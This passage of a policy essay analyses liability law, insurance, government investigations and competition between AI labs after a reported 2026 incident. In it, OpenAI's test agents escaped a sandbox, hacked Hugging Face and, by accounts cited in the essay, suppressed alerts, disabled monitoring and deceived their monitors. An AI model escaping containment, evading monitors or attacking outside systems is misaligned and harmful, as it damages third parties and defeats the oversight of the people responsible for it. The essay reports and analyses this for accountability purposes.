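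California's anti-hacking law is somewhat more favourable to victims. It lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking for damage, and it covers people who knowingly cause unauthorised access as well as those who knowingly carry it out. Another state law, AB 316, stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

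A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is testing these laws. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 and asked for an order forbidding the company and its agents from entering computers without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case of its kind. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

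The group did not own any of the computers, so it is relying on a state law against unfair business practices. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It is not asking for damages. If it wins, OpenAI will have a stronger legal reason to contain its agents, but Hugging Face will not receive any money.

Congress could remove the problem of intent with a new law. On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems, according to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026). The bill supports the case for markets plus clear liability, but it also suggests that the senators do not think current law is clear enough.

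### What Hugging Face asked for instead

Hugging Face never tested these theories. On July 31, a CNN interviewer asked Delangue whether he would take legal action if OpenAI refused his requests. "We don't want to," he replied. He said that AI needed more collaboration and that his company of about 200 people lacked the legal resources or the will to go to court. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reports that Delangue also called the attack a crime and said companies should be accountable for such mistakes.

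Delangue had met OpenAI's executives and made two public requests on July 25, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked for full records of the agents' actions, for researchers everywhere to study, and $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* a few days later.

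OpenAI has since met part of the request for records by giving outside reviewers access to some of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three reviewers, two from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research. OpenAI also published its own technical report. Both accounts are useful, but they are not the raw records. Most researchers still have to rely on other people's selections from the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on their improvised message board.

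There is no public sign that OpenAI granted the computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a programme announced on September 3. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support, starting with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits. That is ten times what Delangue asked for, but Hugging Face is not among the named recipients. Unlike a court award, the programme lets OpenAI choose who gets the help, and it may bring in future customers among organizations that learn to use its tools.

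The Next Web suggests that OpenAI had little reason to pay because $100 million would "set a price" for an accident that is likely to happen again. Such a price would be useful for deterrence, because labs could weigh it against the cost of monitoring.

The Next Web also argues that OpenAI would owe less if the cause was a badly configured sandbox, since one company's mistake calls for an apology and not an industry fund. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) similarly notes that human error would weaken the case for a large industry-wide response. But in a negligence case, a badly configured sandbox would strengthen the claim against OpenAI because it is evidence of carelessness. OpenAI would have a defence if nobody could have foreseen the danger.

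### Why companies settle quietly

Hugging Face and OpenAI had reasons to stay on good terms. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and Hugging Face later became a customer for OpenAI's defensive models. Delangue told CNN that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack. A lawsuit would also have let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security, including the credentials that its accounts had exposed.

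A victim's business relationship with the lab can reduce what the lab pays. Suppose a victim has lost $30 million and has a 40% chance of winning it back in court, so its claim is worth $12 million on average. If suing would cost the victim $5 million in legal fees and $6 million in lost business with the lab, it would gain only $1 million on average. It would therefore accept any settlement above $1 million, though the lab might agree to more to avoid its own legal costs. At $1 million, the lab would pay about 3% of the victim's loss.

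A settlement can deter a lab as well as a court judgment if the lab pays roughly what the court would have ordered, and it saves both sides legal fees. It can also be faster. Herzberg's family, for example, did not have to wait years for a judgment against Uber. But the size of a private settlement usually depends on the victim's bargaining position as well as the victim's loss.

A confidential settlement also keeps customers from learning how serious the accident was and other victims from learning what their claims might be worth. The law stays unclear because no judge decides whether economic loss counts or what a lab must know before a hack is intentional. The next victim must pay to argue the same points again.

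A criminal case doesn't depend on the victim's willingness to sue. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record. At the end of July, Novak saw no indication that OpenAI would face a criminal investigation. Prosecutors would also have to address intent.

### The government investigations

State and federal officials can act when victims won't. The main list of inquiries comes from *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, November 3, 2026). The table adds details from Axios, Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* and the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

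| Investigator | Action | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Served a subpoena, then sued OpenAI on November 16 | Lawsuit filed in San Francisco Superior Court |
| Alabama, Montana and Florida attorneys general | Opened separate inquiries | Under way on November 3 |
| Group of state attorneys general | More than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve documents | Under way on November 3 |
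| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an inquiry | Under way on November 3 |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Sent letters to Altman asking for answers | Under way on November 3 |

The Senate subcommittee can demand information and propose laws, but it cannot order OpenAI to compensate anyone. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law, which mainly covers how companies treat their customers. Neither body had announced a penalty by early December.

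California's lawsuit is the most serious of these threats. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole, and says its safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

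The public nuisance claim avoids some of the obstacles a private victim would face. As attorney general, Bonta can sue on behalf of the public whether or not Hugging Face wants to sue, and he is not trying to recover one company's financial losses. The case also gives some support to people who trust existing law. According to state officials, California's specialised AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but Bonta found older laws to sue under.

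Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order might deter other labs, but the amount OpenAI gave up would have little to do with the harm. An internal test earns nothing directly, so a court could decide that the profit was zero, or that the test helped OpenAI develop products worth billions. Labs can't easily plan their precautions around a penalty that is so hard to predict.

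### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it. They would have investigators start by asking what managers knew and decided.

Nguyen and colleagues' timeline covers the 64 days from May 26, when staff saw the first warning signs, to July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running. OpenAI thought it had stopped training and using the model four days earlier. They also consider it telling that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

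The argument is strongest on liability. Before the agent "went rogue," several people had chosen to leave the monitors off and continue the test. California's AB 316 already applies similar reasoning. If courts and customers blame the agent instead of those people, managers have less reason to weigh the possible harm when they plan the next experiment.

OpenAI tried to isolate the agents, but they used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, so Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Investigators need to understand that behaviour to say which precautions would work next time. But careless managers can still give an agent the chance to behave in a way nobody intended. Bonta combines both points in his lawsuit by accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack other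 companies.

### When fear of lawsuits stops labs from looking

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can make labs less willing to investigate and disclose the risks of their own models. Society relies on labs to find these risks because few others have the access or expertise. But a lab that documents a danger creates evidence that a later accident was foreseeable.

The lawsuits against OpenAI use the company's own publications as evidence. The non-profit's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the test. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published nothing, its opponents might have had less evidence.

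Larger damages could weaken deterrence if they lead a lab to keep fewer records. Suppose a lab faces damages of $20 million and has a 50% chance of being found out. Its expected penalty is $10 million. If the damages double to $40 million but the lab responds by logging and searching less, the chance of being found out might fall to 20%. The expected penalty would then be only $8 million, and the lab would also know less about what its agents are doing.

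Courts have some ways to limit this. They generally don't let a victim use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was careless, so OpenAI's new safeguards should not count against it. They can also punish a company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit. Courts have a much harder time punishing a company for records it never kept or a search it never made, although a court could decide that a reasonable lab would have monitored its agents.

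Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check whether labs are investigating their risks properly. Lawmakers could also keep a lab's candid reports out of damages suits, as federal law does with the NTSB's accident reports. Labs would then risk less by reporting honestly, but a victim like Hugging Face would lose some of its best evidence.

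## Losses larger than the lab, and what insurance adds

A court can order a lab to pay for all the harm its agent did, but the lab can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. A firm with $50 million in assets and no insurance goes bankrupt whether it causes $50 million of harm or $500 million, so the higher damages give it no further reason to be careful.

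This limit matters for disasters much larger than the July break-in. A company that hopes for a valuation above $1 trillion could pay Hugging Face's whole $100 million request many times over.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has advised the White House. In the example, Anthropic is worth $800 billion, and a criminal uses a model it released for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball concludes that "there is little incentive to avoid" such harms if avoiding them costs money today. The same arithmetic applies to an escaped agent as to a released model.

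The company can bear at most 16% of the harm (800/5,000). In the accident model's worked example, the risk a lab accepts is inversely proportional to the loss it bears, so the company would accept 6.25 times (5,000/800) the risk that is best for everyone.

The real gap could be wider, because much of a lab's value is profit that investors expect later, and a disaster would wipe out much of that before a court could award it to anyone. Baker guesses that a $400 billion bill would be enough to put the company out of business. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. In Baker's model, which uses the same kind of curve, the company spends $13.3 million on precaution when the best amount is $35.2 million, and it accepts 12.5 times the best level of risk.

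Baker agrees with Ball about the problem but thinks "little incentive" is too strong, since $40 million is still a reason to act. The numbers are invented, but they show that the missing precaution may be cheap, because an extra $22 million is trivial for a company worth $800 billion.

This problem is less severe under negligence law than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm takes too little care as soon as its assets fall short of the harm. Under negligence, a firm that meets the court's standard owes nothing, so meeting it can be worthwhile even for a firm that could not pay the full damages. On the worked example's curve, counting only damages, this is true if the firm's assets are at least 37% of the harm. Ball's company has assets of only 16% of the harm, so it would save money by falling short of the standard.

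Firms can also limit how much they stand to lose. When it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for spills, shippers and cargo owners looked for ways to reduce their exposure. A lab could likewise leave its riskiest tests to a small contractor with few assets, though there is no sign that any lab hired Irregular for that reason.

### Whether ruin is threat enough

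Fear of bankruptcy may already make founders and staff far more cautious than a model based on average losses suggests, because they hold much of their wealth in the company's shares and would also lose their jobs and reputations. That fear may well be enough to deter them from risking an accident that would only just bankrupt the lab, although Knight Capital's managers also faced ruin and still did not require a second check.

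But once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a lab, a larger one gives the lab no additional commercial reason for caution. Suppose a lab worth $800 billion has time for only one of two precautions. Better network controls would remove a 0.02% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, while better monitoring would remove a 0.01% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The lab chooses the controls because they save it $160 million on average, while the monitoring saves it $80 million. For society, the controls are worth $200 million and the monitoring $500 million. If the founders dread bankruptcy twice as much as assumed in the model, both of the lab's figures double and its choice stays the same.

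Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies the point to the most extreme case in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He says that people who destroy the world also kill themselves, but their own deaths matter less to them than the deaths of eight billion others should.

### How a premium can reward precaution

Liability insurance could help because the insurer would have to pay damages that the lab can't afford. The insurer bases the premium on how likely it thinks a claim is and how large the claim would be. If the insurer can see what precautions the lab takes, it can charge a careful lab less, which gives the lab a reason to prevent harm even when the damages would be more than it could pay.

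Suppose a lab with $50 million in assets runs an experiment that could do $200 million of harm to outsiders. Spending affects risk the same way as in the earlier worked example. For simplicity, the lab has no other losses, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Precaution the lab buys | Risk it accepts | Premium |
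|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.6 | 2% | None |
| Full cover, premium depends on precaution | 3.0 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the lab does | 0 | 10% | 20.0 |
| Lab pays the first 20, same premium whatever it does | 0.69 | 5% | 9.0 |

The lab chooses the amount of precaution that is best for everyone if the insurer can see what precautions it takes. If the insurer can't see them, a fully covered lab has nothing to lose and stops taking care, which economists call moral hazard. A lab that must pay the first $20 million of any claim takes some care, but less than it did without insurance, when it had $50 million at stake.

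A lab might not buy good insurance voluntarily. In the example, precaution and expected losses cost the lab about 2.6 without insurance, while precaution and the premium cost it 4.0 under the best policy. Most of the policy's benefit goes to victims whom the lab could not otherwise have paid.

To set the right premium, an insurer must know how each precaution changes the risk and check that the lab keeps using it. It must also know whether one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) identifies insurers' inability to see or verify AI risk as a central problem.

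Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* why insurers' usual method of learning from past claims works badly for AI agents. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims describe much weaker agents. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test the agents directly and use the scores to set premiums, much as cyber insurers can hire friendly hackers to probe a client's network. This approach is weaker for internal experiments, which labs often run because nobody yet knows what the agent can do.

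### What insurance covered in 2026

Most insurance policies that might pay for harm caused by AI do not mention it. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and find most of it in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain. An ordinary cyber or property policy may cover the resulting losses.

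Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, the exclusions remove general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries that generative AI causes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use them. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer might not add it to every policy.

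The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. It removes coverage for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The word "development" matters for agent experiments because a lab could argue that an internal test was neither use nor deployment, but could hardly deny that it was developing AI.

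Even without an exclusion, a lab might struggle to claim for a break-in like the one in July. General liability policies pay mainly for injuries and damaged property, and Hugging Face's losses consisted largely of investigation and rebuilding. Cyber policies mainly protect a company against attacks on its own systems. OpenAI's policy might pay to clean up its research cluster, but whether such a policy covers an attack *by* the policyholder's agents depends on the wording. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that AI cover is splitting across several types of policy, leaving gaps between them.

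The victim's own cyber insurance may be easier to claim on, and it could improve deterrence because an insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. The insurer also has more lawyers than a 200-person company and less reason to stay friendly with the lab.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions policies from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's of London. But in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports that the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's new company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a stake in this gap in cover, but the filings support her.

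The insurance available to labs is small relative to their size. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover for emerging AI risks of up to $300 million, though sources disputed the figure. That is 0.006% of the loss in Ball's example. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

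Insurance can fail to cover losses much smaller than a catastrophe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to EconoFact, some labs have considered "self-insuring", or setting aside investors' money for future claims. This avoids moral hazard, because the lab still pays for its own accidents. But it doesn't let the lab pay for a larger accident, since the investors' money was already at risk.

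For a large lab, an insurer's inspections matter more than its money. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, though Trout works for a company that insures AI and may be optimistic about how quickly the market can grow. Even policies that large would add little to what the biggest labs can already pay, but an insurer with billions at stake would have good reason to check whether anyone is monitoring the tests.

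### What cyber insurance suggests

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and Trout and colleagues treat it partly as a warning. Cyber insurers also began with silent coverage, which led to expensive disputes over what a policy included. Trout and colleagues want clear policy wording on which AI losses are covered, and a shared database of incidents so that each insurer can learn from more than its own claims.

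Insurers have also been weak inspectors. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that cyber insurance still rests mainly on what companies report about their own security. An insurer could refuse to pay when a company lacks the safeguards it promised, but insurers have not used claims to enforce those promises, perhaps because they fear losing customers or losing in court. A lab that promised to monitor every test might face no consequences from its insurer for leaving the monitors off.

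Surveys cited by Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers could make the same mistake. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Secrecy after an attack makes it harder for insurers to learn which safeguard failed. American companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, because communications made to obtain legal advice can be kept out of court. Lawyers may also discourage a detailed written report, since an opponent might obtain it. These practices can protect the company in a lawsuit, but they deprive the insurer of the best evidence. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A lab facing a large lawsuit might still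 prefer to keep the report private and give up the insurance money.

### Requiring insurance or a guarantee

If judgment-proof firms buy too little insurance, a government can require them to have it. Shavell (2005), in a paper on compulsory insurance and minimum assets, explains that firms unable to pay for the harm they might do will engage in dangerous activities too often and too carelessly. A premium that covers the full expected harm discourages both, because the lab must pay the premium before running the experiment.

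The main objection is that compulsory insurance can make labs less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions, as in the table. *LawAI Research Notes I* warns that the distortions are worst in types of insurance where claims take a long time to appear and information is poor. Both are true of agent experiments. Insurers can also cover only so much. No lab could buy cover for a $5 trillion loss, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban, while a requirement of only $1 billion would do almost nothing about Ball's problem.

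*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide the insurance and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in surveys scored with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answers and predict other people's, and answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than predicted. This encourages honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when they sincerely believed that their test networks were closed.

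A financial guarantee avoids the need to find a willing insurer. Before a risky experiment, the lab would have to show that it had enough money, or a bond from a bank, to pay for the harm the experiment might do. A lab with $50 million could not run the experiment in the table that might do $200 million in harm unless it found a backer for the other $150 million, and the backer would want to know about the sandbox. The required amount could rise with the agent's abilities and its access to outside systems.

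But somebody must estimate the possible harm before the test shows what the agent can do. A high estimate would shut out small labs and university researchers, however careful, while large companies such as OpenAI could easily provide the guarantee. No single company could provide one for the very largest disasters.

A proposal in Lawfare would make the leading labs jointly responsible for catastrophic damage beyond what the lab at fault can pay. It is modeled on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed competitor's debts (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each lab would have a financial reason to watch the others. But a lab can't easily see inside a rival's experiments, and a careful lab could go bankrupt because of a reckless one.

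### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil proposes making labs pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he observes that compensating for a million deaths caused by an AI system would bankrupt its developer. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. These payments, beyond the victim's actual loss, would reflect the danger the developer had created.

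A LawAI commentary gives an example in which an AI system harms 100 people in a clinical trial by $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. A company worth $800 billion can pay $2 billion but not $1 trillion, so it has a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk while it is still solvent.

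The main objection is that nobody can measure a 0.2% chance of something that has never happened. If the court estimates 0.02%, the punitive damages fall to $200 million, and if it estimates 2%, they rise to $20 billion. Weil suggests estimating the probability of particular routes to disaster from tests of the model, which would at least give the court some evidence to examine. Even so, two competent experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

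Labs might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk behind them. Weil acknowledges this danger and would set higher damages where precautions against the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

If a court found that the test behind the July break-in carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the lab would owe $100 million in punitive damages under the proposal, equal to the value of the computing power Delangue asked for. Hugging Face would first have to win an ordinary claim, despite the difficulties with economic loss and intent. The proposal would also give labs another reason not to search their own logs, since a lab could owe far more for a minor break-in than the damage it caused.

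## Whether competition between labs raises or lowers care

Competition can make labs more or less careful, depending on what customers want. If customers want the newest model, a lab that spends an extra month testing a sandbox can lose more in business to rivals than it spends on staff and computing. But a careful lab can take business from a careless one if customers want the safest model and can tell which one it is.

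### When care means delay

Suppose two labs each choose between testing carefully and going fast. The table gives invented profits, in hundreds of millions of dollars, before subtracting any losses from accidents.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| Lab A goes fast | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

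If B is careful, A earns 14 by going fast and 10 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 7 by going fast and 4 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by going fast whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a lab that goes fast also faces an expected loss of its own, because its agents may escape and it may then lose customers or have to pay for repairs or damages. If that loss is above 4, each lab does better by being careful, whatever the other lab does. If it is below 3, both labs still go fast. If it is between 3 and 4, one lab goes fast and the other does better by staying careful.

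A threshold of 4 corresponds to $400 million. If going fast adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, the accident must cost the lab more than $4 billion for the lab to choose care. If only half of accidents are discovered and traced to the lab, the figure rises to $8 billion. That is about 0.6% of OpenAI's latest target valuation, so even a weak reaction from investors could be enough, if they react to harm to outsiders at all. The table includes that harm only if someone makes the lab pay for it.

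The formal version of the argument that competition lowers care goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first appeared in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A careless winner may cause a disaster that hits every team. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can make a disaster more likely. A lab running unsafe agent experiments may have less selfish reason to be careful than the teams in the model, because if its agents escape, most of the damage may fall on outsiders.

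Labs that expect to compete for years may be able to agree to be careful. Each can promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to go fast permanently if the other breaks the deal. A lab that breaks it gains 4 immediately and loses 3 in every later round, so it will keep the deal if it values each round at least 4/7 (about 57%) as much as the one before.

This works only if each lab can see what the other is doing. Outsiders took four months to link OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems, and a rival would have just as much trouble spotting a missing monitor. It also fails if one lab can get so far ahead that there are no later rounds.

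Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, however, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. An inspector who confirmed that a rival's sandbox was sound could reduce the pressure to race, but one who also revealed how good the rival's next model was might increase it.

### When buyers pay for care

In a model of the market for AI services by Tsoy, competition can make firms more careful. One provider supplies an AI model to several client firms that compete with one another. They might be travel agencies using it to run their chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs the agency money or reputation, and safety training makes such mistakes rarer. The companies act in this order:

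1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from the others. The agency gains from this, although the business only moves from one firm to another.

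Competition can bring the amount of safety data much closer to the level that is best for the agencies and their customers together. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, doubling the safety data halves the cost of mistakes, and the provider does little safety training itself. If the best level is 100, Tsoy's formulas give about 63 as the level that maximizes the agencies' joint profit and about 97 as the level under competition.

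The provider may still invest too little. Suppose better training would cost the provider $3 million and save each of the five agencies $1 million, and the provider could negotiate a fee increase of half that saving from each. The provider would earn only $2.5 million from the training, so it would not pay for it, even though the agencies would save $5 million in total. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each bargains alone.

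Even in this model, more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because it also lowers the agencies' profits. Lower profits leave them less reason to pay for improvements, and total spending on safety can fall as a result.

Tsoy's results cover everyday errors, not catastrophes. The main model has only one lab, so the competition is between that lab's clients. Tsoy treats competing labs briefly, as an extension.

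The biggest limit in applying Tsoy's analysis to agent experiments is who bears the cost of an accident. In the analysis, the agencies care about safety because the chatbot's mistakes cost them money, and the provider cares because it can charge more for a safer model. If an accident costs the agencies nothing, Tsoy's formulas give no extra safety spending by anyone. An agent that escapes from an internal test and breaks into a stranger's servers is close to that case, unless clients take the break-in as a warning about the product.

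Competition for staff may do more to raise care than competition for customers, since researchers can often see how a lab runs its tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says similar pressure sometimes comes from customers and the media.

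This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. It is still plausible because good researchers are scarce and a lab can't easily hide a missing monitor from the researchers who would work without it. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

### What the labs said and did in 2026

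The labs' public statements in 2026 describe a situation much like the two-lab game. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several labs signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day.

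Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that the damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. If that continues, a small lead could grow quickly, and that is when rivals find it hardest to keep promises to each other.

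He also separated the steps a lab could take alone from those it could not. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but he wrote that limits on the pace of progress would need industry-wide agreement and government support. A lab in the two-lab game would behave similarly, taking a precaution that delays it only slightly whatever its rival does, but accepting a long delay only if its rival delays too.

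Statements like these are weak evidence by themselves, because a careless lab would rather blame competition than its managers. The labs' actions are more informative, and they fit the game less closely than the statements do.

OpenAI unilaterally paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It did so again in late September after its agents escaped from another sandbox, according to a headline linked from Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A lab in the two-lab game would never do this unless it expected going fast to do it more harm than good. OpenAI may well have expected that after July, when its agents had compromised its own systems and it was hoping to sell shares. Or the pauses may have been short enough that it lost little ground. Either way, competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing unilaterally. But both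 pauses followed an escape, so they are weak evidence of whether a lab will slow down before one.

Labs kept releasing new models. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. Hassabis had backed Amodei's call, but in November Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, reported that Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, the same month.

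These releases show that the flow of new products had not visibly slowed two months after the companies publicly agreed to slow down. They don't prove that either company broke its word, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and some of the work must have begun before September. A frequent release schedule also doesn't show how carefully a lab runs its internal tests.

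### Sacks's reply

Sacks answered that the labs needed no permission. He wrote that since Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin reports that he accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In the Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网 summarizes, he called the industry a duopoly and said that making safe products was a basic duty, which he thought the labs seemed to be using as a bargaining chip.

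Any lab is free to slow down by itself, but in the two-lab game, a lab that slows down while its rival goes fast earns 4 instead of 7. Telling each lab that it is free to be careful doesn't change that. An agreement between the labs might, but agreements between competitors to hold back their products face the closest antitrust scrutiny, and Sacks opposed the waiver that would have protected such an agreement.

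Sacks's position makes more sense if liability is strong. A lab that expects to lose more than 4 by going fast will be careful without any agreement, so the antitrust question does not arise. But courts have not yet established a penalty for harm to outsiders.

He also has a good point about many of the precautions that were missing in July. Monitoring takes extra computing power, but it is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than abandoning the race. Anthropic could have checked in almost no time whether its contractor's test network was connected to the internet. The gain from skipping precautions like these is far below 4, and a lab can take them without a treaty with its rivals. Competition better explains a decision to keep a suspicious test running, or to start the next training run before the safeguards are ready.

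### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers want a court order against the alleged agreement and three times their damages.

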